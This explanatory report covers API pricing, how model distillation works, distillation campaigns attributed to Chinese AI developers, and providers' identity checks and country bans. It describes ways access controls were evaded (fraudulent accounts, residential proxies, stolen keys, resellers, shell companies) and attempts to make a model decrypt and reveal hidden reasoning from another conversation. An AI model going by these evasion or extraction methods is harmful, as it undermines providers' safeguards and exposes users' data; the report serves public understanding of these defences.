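# Open API sales and access controls at AI companies: identity checks, usage limits and the copying of models

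## How AI companies sell access, and why a customer can become a copier

Providers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that build large language models and sell access to them. They keep the models on servers they control, and customers use them through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text over the internet, the model generates a reply, and the customer pays according to how much text went in and came out.

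Language models are trained on text, and the replies are text, so a customer who stores enough of them can train another model on them. Developers call this distillation. If the customer is a rival, the provider has sold it part of what a very expensive training run produced, for some tens of dollars per million words. Providers therefore use access controls to limit who may query the model, how much they may query it, and what they get back. These controls range from checking a customer's identity papers to capping requests per minute. The subject is difficult mostly because they affect honest customers too.

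### One request, from key to bill

A developer who wants to build on a model opens an account, adds a payment method and creates an API key, a secret string that software uses like a password. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, every request includes the key, and OpenAI counts the usage towards the key's organisation and project. Anyone who has the key can run up charges on that account, so OpenAI tells customers not to share it or leave it in code that runs in a browser. A revoked key stops working within seconds.

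Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes a request that contains the messages so far and a limit on the length of the reply. The model then generates the next message. Length is measured in tokens, and customers pay by the token. Tokens are pieces of text that average about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The API keeps no memory between requests, so software that holds a conversation must resend the earlier turns each time.

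The reply comes with a record of the tokens used. OpenAI also returns a unique identifier for the request, how much remains of the account's rate limit (the cap on requests or tokens in a given time), and when the count resets. The provider can therefore measure each account's usage exactly, but it can't tell from these records who is behind the account or what happens to the text once the customer has it.

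The bill is then a matter of multiplication. Leaving aside a discount for repeated input, OpenAI computes it as:

cost = (input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input price) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output price)

In early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's stronger models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A request with 105 input tokens and 239 output tokens would cost about half a cent. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session on the older and slightly more expensive Opus 5, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, costs 70.5 cents, including 8 cents for running time. Prices vary widely between models. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for its flagship GPT-6 Astra and 50 cents for the small GPT-6 Luna.

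Both companies halve the price for customers who can wait for their answers. Anthropic's batch service takes large volumes of requests and returns the results later. This suits a lot of ordinary work, such as sorting a million old documents. It also suits collecting training data, so a copier whose account hasn't raised suspicion can get the discount too.

### Four ways to buy

The simplest arrangement, in which customers pay the provider directly per token, also lets the provider see the most. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes developers as having near-total visibility into their own APIs: the prompts, account details, network address and pattern of use over time.

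A flat monthly subscription gives the customer a usage allowance instead of charging by the token. OpenAI's plans have limits per five-hour window and per week, and faster modes use up the allowance more quickly. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can sign in with a ChatGPT subscription or enter an API key and pay by the token, so the same model may answer the same prompt under either pricing plan. Within the allowance, an extra answer costs the subscriber nothing, so someone who uses all of it gets much more text for the money than someone who asks a few questions a day.

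Cloud platforms are the third route. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer other companies' models alongside their own storage and computing. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which also sends the invoice. AWS promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer, and CNAS concludes that the developer may see little or nothing of what such a customer does. But customers can also use Amazon's marketplace to buy access to a platform that Anthropic runs itself. In that case, Anthropic counts the tokens and reports the total to Amazon every hour.

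Aggregators such as OpenRouter and Eden AI give a customer one connection to the models of many providers. Application developers like them because they can send each query to the cheapest suitable model and switch when one provider has an outage. An aggregator can send requests under its own credentials and network address, which hides the customer from the provider. It may also spread one customer's requests across several providers, so that none of them sees all the requests.

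CNAS argues that the motive to look for copiers weakens from developer to cloud company to aggregator. A developer's business depends on having a better model than its competitors. A cloud company benefits from offering as many models as possible, and the big American ones also host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, three Chinese developers whom Anthropic has accused of copying. An aggregator earns more by passing on more requests. This argument rests on incentives, and a cloud company with a large stake in one developer may well behave differently, but it explains why a developer's controls on its direct sales cover only some of the access to its models.

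### Two meanings of "open"

People call an AI model "open" in two largely unrelated senses. In the first, the provider keeps the model and sells its replies to anyone who signs up. In the second, anyone may download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on their own machines. This second kind is called an open-weight model, and once its weights are public, no provider controls access to it.

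A model can be open in both senses, since a cloud company can sell queries to an open-weight model that the buyer could also have downloaded. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are open only in the sense that their makers sell queries, and access controls matter only for models like these. Providers still exclude some countries, and OpenAI offers certain models for biology and cybersecurity only to customers it has approved.

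### How distillation works

Distillation had a narrower meaning when Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the technique in 2015. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney". In the original method, a student model learns to match a teacher model's whole distribution. An API customer normally receives only "Canberra". Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, therefore calls the technical form impossible through an API and describes today's practice as a kind of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model generated.

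The current method runs roughly as follows:

1. The copier chooses a skill, say repairing faulty programs, and prepares a large set of prompts that exercise it.
2. Its software sends the prompts to the teacher and stores each answer beside its prompt.
3. It throws out duplicates, failures and wrong answers, often with a model's help.
4. It fine-tunes the student on what is left. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learnt language from a large body of text.

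In the last step the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make that answer more probable. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the procedure minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for the token that the teacher actually produced. Nothing in this requires a view of the teacher's weights. A security team that keeps intruders out of the servers does nothing to prevent it.

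Buying a stronger model's outputs as training data costs little by the industry's standards. Lambert puts the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, at 20 billion tokens, and says a developer could build such a set from a stronger model's outputs. At Opus 5.5's list price, 20 billion output tokens cost $400,000, or $200,000 through the batch service, before the cost of the prompts. The copier also needs a capable student model and the computers to train it, but a developer short of chips can in effect rent the provider's by the token. Lambert points out that a research cluster requires a large financial commitment in advance, while an API is pay-as-you-go.

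Lambert writes that researchers have seen many cases in which training on a particular teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse. He treats mixing such data into a training programme as a research problem in itself.

Distillation now takes three main forms, which *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) groups under that one name. The simplest is the imitation of answers, described in the steps above, which needs only the text that every customer receives. CNAS lists data cleaning separately. In data cleaning, the teacher model filters errors and junk out of material the copier already owns. Lambert regards this sort of processing as most of what goes on, and as rather harmless.

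A student model can learn more from another model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text generated on the way to an answer, than from its answers alone. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student model very little, while the trace contains the method, including failed attempts, checks and changes of approach. Providers now mostly hide these traces for that reason.

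In the remaining form, the copier sends the student's attempts to the teacher, which returns scores instead of text to copy. The copier uses these scores for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the student attempts a problem many times and the procedure reinforces whatever scored well. Where a short program can verify the result, as with arithmetic, an expensive grader is unnecessary. But CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase into another programming language with every interconnected feature intact, where only a highly capable model can judge whether the attempt succeeded. If the teacher returns a score without commentary, nearly all the tokens in the exchange are input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens.

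A copier can buy grades for its student's attempts, but the student has to generate those attempts itself, on the copier's own chips. Lambert notes that generating them takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and he concludes that distillation gets harder as this kind of training becomes more important. By contrast, CNAS stresses that a student that has first imitated a strong teacher solves more of the problems in reinforcement learning, and so has more successes to learn from. Both effects are probably real, and neither source measures which is larger.

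### Ordinary practice, with and without permission

Distillation is an accepted practice in the AI industry. Providers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for sale. The image-generation company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model and released the smaller versions with open weights. OpenAI has offered business customers tools to train custom models on its outputs, although it has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and is winding it down. The White House condemns Chinese distillation campaigns but has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

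Whether training on a model's outputs counts as illicit copying depends on the provider's permission. Providers' terms of service have long forbidden customers to use outputs for competing models. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers worried about this ban in 2022 and 2023, then largely stopped because no provider took action against any of them. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their queries to models whose authors allow distillation, but the setting is off by default.

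The best-known admission came from Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI. Testifying in his own lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, he conceded to opposing lawyers that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Sokhansanj quotes him as saying that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". According to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, he added that using other AIs "to validate your AI" is standard practice.

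Musk's statement is strong evidence about xAI, because he was speaking against his own company's interest, but it is weaker evidence about other companies. A witness who has just admitted something awkward has a strong incentive to call it normal, and validating a model can mean only comparing its answers with another model's. Semafor judged the practice to be common but becoming less accepted.

Adversarial distillation is the current term for distilling a provider's model without permission, usually through disguised accounts. CNAS uses the term only for distillation on behalf of foreign adversaries. Under that definition, xAI's use of OpenAI's models would not count, regardless of OpenAI's terms, though the provider's loss is much the same wherever the copier is based. Neither definition settles whether such copying is legally theft.

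### One product, two kinds of buyer

An engineer fixing a program and a competitor collecting training examples can send the same request for a worked solution to a programming problem, and both get the same answer at the same price. They differ in how they use the text afterwards, which the provider can't see. Controls therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as high volume, repetitive prompts or doubtful account details, and some honest customers show all of these. A company that tests its own software with a million similar questions looks much like a copier.

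A provider could avoid the problem if it stopped selling queries and kept its best models for its own products. Lambert expects no leading company to do this soon, because an API is too basic an offering to drop. His prediction has held so far, with GPT-6 Astra on the price lists in autumn 2026.

A provider wants to protect its investment in training, but stricter checks at sign-up can lose it buyers. CNAS holds that helping a competitor costs a developer more than the competitor pays in fees, which seems right when the provider has already identified the copier. The decision is usually harder, because the provider is choosing a rule that will catch a few copiers and inconvenience thousands of paying customers.

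Misuse and copying are different problems, though the same identity check may help prevent both. A copier needs millions of fairly good answers, while a criminal who wants help with an intrusion needs only one good one. Sokhansanj asks policymakers to decide which problem they are trying to solve before they choose a remedy, and he doubts that anyone yet knows how much distillation adds to the spread of dangerous capabilities.

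Users also have an interest in privacy and equal access. A provider looking for copiers has to examine what customers write, but business customers of the cloud companies are paying partly for a promise not to pass their prompts on. Access becomes less equal when a control mainly affects people who lack the right documents, are in the wrong country, or do unusual but legitimate work. Developers of open models belong to that last group, and Sokhansanj warns that poorly targeted measures against distillation could keep them from competing at all.

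## How copying campaigns get in: false accounts, resellers and shared subscriptions

Anthropic doesn't sell its Claude models in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in bulk therefore has to get access under another name. Most public information about how this works comes from American providers describing accounts they have closed.

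In its first disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of these and may have been the most selective. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide and to write out step by step the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. It also asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks it wanted for training its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's abilities in programming and using software tools.

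Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that a copier with working accounts can switch models about as easily as any other customer.

### From millions of exchanges to hundreds of millions

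OpenAI sent Congress a memo on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's post. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using "obfuscated methods" to get round OpenAI's defences and "free-ride" on American models. The memo also mentioned Chinese university laboratories. Just Security reports that OpenAI also claimed DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

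Google reported that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge but did not name them. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google saw such attempts increase in the last quarter of 2025.

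These numbers look small compared with those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. The table compares the publication's two counts.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
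| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | – |
| SenseTime | not named | no total | – |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. The two totals are not a reliable measure of how much copying grew, because they cover different periods and Anthropic improved its detection in between. Some of the increase is probably traffic it would previously have missed. Not every exchange became an example for a student model to imitate, either. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

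OpenAI's most detailed account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, followed on 30 September. The operators wanted reasoning traces, which OpenAI encrypts. Among other things, they tried to get a model in one conversation to decrypt and write out the hidden reasoning from another. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports a low volume of requests from 1 July, then 16,000 from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four per user. OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded. It later found related prompts across more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, and says it had shut down the whole cluster by 28 July.

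There were many other campaigns on OpenAI's platform. By November, the company said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, a pace that had risen sharply over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

### Where the accounts come from

Alibaba's campaign is a large-scale example of the basic method. According to Anthropic, the company used two main pools of accounts. Operators opened the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first pool with disposable email addresses, paid for them with virtual cards, and connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from a household. When Anthropic closed this pool, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the other. At the campaign's peak, over 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges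 a day.

Other accounts belong to real customers who don't know that anyone else is using them. Anthropic says that the services supplying copiers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. Its report also gives an example of how ordinary criminals get such keys. A French-speaking hacker downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. In a related series of break-ins, the intruders took AI keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks. They wanted it for further hacking, but it would have worked equally well for distillation. When someone uses a stolen key, the provider sees a customer who has already passed its checks, and the real owner gets the bill.

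Generous access programmes also create openings for fraud. In February Anthropic said people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. It has since tightened verification for all three.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

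The agencies also described the companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A team that takes turns on one subscription can use up its whole allowance, and so pays much less per token than an API customer would. The account can have a valid card and a real person's name. The main problem is that too many people are using it, so the agencies advise providers to compare usage with the size of the subscription.

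Copiers can use several of these routes at once. The agencies describe traffic spread across direct APIs, cloud platforms and aggregators, with software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made a similar claim in July, saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that moved rapidly between access methods (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). If this is right, a provider that closes one route completely may see copying fall on its own platform while the copier continues elsewhere.

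### The reseller's business

Much of the traffic passes through proxy resellers, which people in China call "transfer stations." A reseller holds many accounts with American providers and sells access to customers the providers won't serve. Its server forwards each customer's request under one of these accounts and passes back the answer.

Most discussion of resellers concerns copying, but a reseller doesn't need copiers in order to have a business. Anthropic came across several other kinds of customer while it was investigating different problems:

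- A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the "people" were Claude. In two weeks in April 2026 it generated about 2.36 million messages, and it relied on Chinese resellers for its supply of accounts.
- A single account, opened from a randomly generated email address, turned out to be serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.
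- A platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve had dozens of users, many of them virologists. Its developers did their own programming through resellers.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were alarming, so they aren't a fair sample of the trade. In a month of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The typical customer of a transfer station is probably someone who wants a good model for their work but lives in a country where it isn't officially available.

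These ordinary customers give a copier cover. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. A provider that inspects one of these accounts may find a student's essay, a broken spreadsheet formula and several hundred programming exercises, with only the exercises meant for training. But mixing hides the copier better than it hides the reseller. Anthropic identified the smallpox-family account by the connections it shared with an account farm the company had already banned, without needing to know what any of the account's customers were doing.

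Bans achieve little because a reseller loses only an email address, a card number and any remaining allowance when a provider closes an account. It keeps its customers, who connect through the reseller's server and may never notice that their requests now go through a different account. Opening a replacement account is therefore nearly always worthwhile. Just Security writes that new accounts appeared within hours of Anthropic's bans. The developers of the life-science platform took a few days to open new accounts, and within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

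Several copiers may also use the same reseller. Some of the accounts behind Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Anthropic. Breaking up one network can therefore interrupt several campaigns, but finding an account's operator doesn't establish who was copying through it.

### Answers collected from other people's questions

Someone copying a model can buy its answers from a reseller instead of querying the model directly. Resellers pass prompts and answers between their customers and the provider, so they can store every exchange, and Anthropic says many do so without telling their customers. They can then sell the exchanges as training data, in addition to charging the customers who asked the questions.

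SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts of this kind. It bought them from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. Account checks can't catch such a purchase, because the copier doesn't open an account to get the transcripts. The traffic looks normal too, since the questions came from people who wanted the answers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learnt of the purchases, but SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, which would have left evidence. A company that bought transcripts and wrote its own software might leave none.

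According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that the purpose was to collect users' exchanges with the models for training. That is plausible, but the range of models is weak evidence for it. People use resellers to get models they can't get otherwise, and customers in China don't need one to reach a Chinese model. If MiniMax secretly owns the service, that seems a better reason for suspicion.

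Moonshot and DeepSeek also took genuine questions from their own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude, and showed customers Claude's answers as though Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of outside programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then ran their saved conversations through Claude to produce training data.

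These three companies still needed false accounts, so a provider has some chance of catching them. But the prompts came from real people doing real work, and were not repetitive like a list prepared for distillation.

The accused companies' own customers suffer most directly. One engineer who thought he was using Kimi revealed working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Requests that DeepSeek passed on exposed the credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic had no agreement with any of these people, but it held their data and read enough of it to describe it in a public report.

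### How the providers decided who was responsible

Anthropic has described its methods for the February cases in general terms. It compared network addresses, the technical details attached to requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The evidence for each campaign was a little different:

- DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared methods of payment and coordinated timing. Anthropic says that it traced them to specific researchers.
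- Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to connect. Details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- In MiniMax's case, Anthropic checked the timing of the traffic against the company's published product plans.

A link to a named employee is much stronger evidence than a Chinese network address, which anyone can rent. The link does not show whether the employee was acting on the company's instructions, though thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges are hard to explain as an employee's private project.

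OpenAI was more cautious about attributing the July campaign. According to The Tribune, it said it couldn't tell whether all the operators belonged to a single actor, and it attributed only a core cluster to "individuals associated with Moonshot AI". The 15,000 users therefore can't all be counted as Moonshot's. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI's November update attributed some further attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

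In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make broader claims, and some of the details are inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1 came out. The models they say Moonshot distilled include GPT-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so there was no access control to get around. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for who copied which model and when, though they don't mean that the campaigns never happened.

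Their most consequential claim about a single product is that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, to train its Kimi K3. Kratsios had made the same claim on X in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the claim. Anthropic says Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes in any detail is Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up. The government may well have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish.

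### The denials

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Even OpenAI did not accuse Moonshot of copying its models at that point. Its president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to judge, according to Tom's Hardware. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the White House's claim, and that some credited K3's technical innovations. The denial and the criticism concerned only K3 and came before the September disclosures, so they don't address Anthropic's later charge that Moonshot had passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's.

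The Chinese government has replied more often. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July a Foreign Ministry spokesman credited China's progress in AI to "self-reliance" and objected to politicising technology.

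The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest answer on 9 September, a day after the agencies' advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. According to a longer report in Chinese, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry also objected to the regional restrictions in American companies' user agreements. It regards these as unfair terms that a few companies can impose because of their market position, and suspects the accusations are meant to justify them.

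The charge of double standards has some force now that Musk has admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. The comparison with Chinese models is weaker. The ministry itself says that China's open-source models are available to foreign companies, so an American developer can generally use them without setting up a false account. The argument that everybody distils also doesn't address stolen cards, false names or customers whose requests were sent to another company without their knowledge. On those points, the ministry says only that there is no evidence.

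Outsiders can't settle that, because the providers hold the account records, payment details and prompts. The providers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and argued in its February post that distillation campaigns strengthen the case for them. Agreement between the providers is weaker evidence than it would be if they reached their conclusions independently, because they exchange technical indicators.

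Some independent evidence shows that the technique works, though not who used it. Tom's Hardware reports that in early July outside researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and recovered hidden reasoning by feeding it in encrypted form to a weaker model from the same provider. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. The attack the providers describe was therefore possible at the time they say it happened.

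The campaigns are unlikely to be an invention. Two competing companies have published dates, account numbers and methods, and in doing so have admitted that thousands of fraudulent customers got past them. Readers still have to rely largely on the providers' word for the exact volumes and for which companies were behind the accounts.

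## Checking who the customer is

Alibaba's operators opened thousands of Claude accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual cards, which anyone can get in bulk. Providers have responded by asking some customers for proof that is harder to get in bulk, such as a passport, a face scan or an entry in a company register. Banks have long done the same, calling it know-your-customer (KYC). OpenAI introduced such a check for API customers in April 2025, and Anthropic followed in 2026.

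### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI checks people and companies separately, and a product may require either check or both. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the procedure works like this:

1. OpenAI asks a customer to verify before using a certain product, model or feature.
2. The customer photographs a physical identity document, such as a passport, driving licence or residence permit, from a country on OpenAI's list. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital licences.
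3. OpenAI may also request a selfie, which has to match the portrait on the document.
4. A company gives its legal name, its address and an account of what it does or wants the service for. OpenAI may also request a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant can act for the company. It may compare the answers with official registers and screen the company for compliance or other risks.
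5. OpenAI approves the application, declines it or asks for more information.

Requiring a physical document makes it harder to use a bought or edited passport image, and the selfie is meant to catch people who present someone else's document. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* describes a more elaborate camera check in June 2026, when a ChatGPT user had to record a live video of themselves turning their head and blinking, which a printed photograph can't do.

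Developers on OpenAI's forum say that Persona, an outside identity verification company, examines the documents. In the thread *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer says OpenAI refused them access even though they had passed Persona's check.

### From four organisations a year to one

Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that when OpenAI announced the check, one identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations couldn't qualify. OpenAI gave safety as its reason. The analyst firm Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, thought OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single client organisation. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* noted that OpenAI had recently said it had removed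 some accounts in China and North Korea. Wallstreetcn saw the 90-day rule as a barrier to people who register accounts in bulk, including those who want to train other models.

OpenAI has since tightened the rule. A person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI no longer mentions another chance after 90 days. It also warns that repeated attempts may lead to a block. Under the old rule, a reseller could have used one passport to verify about four organisations a year.

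This also affects honest people, such as a consultant who sets up systems for several clients or an employee with a project of their own. Even the old rule caused trouble. In *Unable to reset the verification link*, a developer who had spent over a month trying to verify a work account was using a personal one instead and facing unexpected charges. Another forum member guessed that the developer had already used their identity to verify a different account.

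OpenAI requires verification for a rather odd collection of things. In 2025, according to the help page that a user quoted in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, it unlocked two features:

- Streaming from the reasoning model o3, which means that the customer receives the reply piece by piece while the model is still generating it.
- Reasoning summaries, which are short accounts of how a model reached its answer, for o3 and three related models.

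Developers later complained in *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?* that unverified customers could use GPT-5 too, but not stream it. More recently, OpenAI warns in *Reasoning models* that developers may need to verify before getting summaries from its latest reasoning models. It gives the same warning for the GPT Image models in *Image generation*.

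Preventing copying can't be the only reason for this list. Withholding streaming doesn't hinder a copier, whose software can wait for a complete answer, but it leaves a chat assistant's users looking at an empty screen. Restricting reasoning summaries makes more sense, because a summary gives a student model some of the method behind an answer, though much less than a full reasoning trace would. But a copier who only wants finished answers to imitate can collect them from any model open to unverified customers.

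In the forum thread *Why do some models require verification?*, a developer who could use GPT-5.2 Pro without verifying asked why GPT-5 required it. One forum member attributed the difference to different levels of risk. Another called that explanation a fabrication and suspected that OpenAI wanted to be able to ban individuals for life.

### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic's documents are much the same as OpenAI's, and it also uses Persona. The table compares the two companies' help pages.

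| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it asks | For certain products, features, models or programmes | For certain capabilities, or during integrity and safety checks |
| From a person | Physical government ID, and a selfie on request | Physical government ID, and sometimes a live selfie |
| From a company | Legal name, address, official documents, and a tax or registration number on request | Legal name, address and registration number, plus a person's ID |
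| Accounts per person | One | No limit stated |
| After a failed check | No manual override, and a retry or appeal only in some cases | Several attempts, then a help form |

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the checks cover "a few use cases" but doesn't specify them, as Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted. This may hinder people trying to copy the model, who can't easily prepare for a check if they don't know which accounts will face one. But honest developers can't plan for a check either, and they may already have customers depending on the account when Anthropic asks for identification.

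The checks attracted more attention in June 2026, when, according to Wallstreetcn, Anthropic emailed many Claude users about a new privacy policy that provided for identity and age verification from 8 July. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that some users might need a government document and, in some cases, a selfie. ChatGPT users began to report requests for face scans the same month. Some of these checks are unrelated to copying. Since January, OpenAI had been estimating users' ages from their behaviour, and adults it mistook for minors had to verify their age to lift the restrictions.

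Anthropic's stricter checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups make sense, because applicants for special terms expect to prove that they qualify and the terms can be generous. Anthropic offers verified heads of research groups a team subscription and lets them add members at no charge for up to a year. Someone posing as the head of a research group could therefore get several accounts from one successful application.

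### Bans by country and by owner

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. It won't knowingly sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the subsidiary has a local address, a local bank card and a director with a Singaporean passport.

A provider can fairly easily enforce a ban on a country, at least against people who don't disguise themselves, by checking the network address, payment card and identity document. Complying with an identity check can also lead to a ban, since Anthropic lists account creation from an unsupported location among the reasons for banning someone after verification.

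An ownership ban requires much more work. A business register can confirm that a company exists and who its directors are, but the shareholder may be a company in another country, which is itself owned by a third. The provider has to trace the owners to the end of the chain, and a buyer who wants to hide can add another company to it.

Brokers who resell Claude set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. The story is third-hand, since DT Next took it from a South Korean newspaper that cited the American outlet The Information, but it is plausible because Anthropic has separately accused MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company. Such shell companies are properly registered,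 so a check against the company register will find nothing wrong.

A provider that enforces these bans loses sales. Anthropic may have earned $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 from users who broke its access rules, or 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, took the figures from the newspaper Vedomosti, which cited the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. The figures cover both unauthorised resale and use in excluded countries, including Russia.

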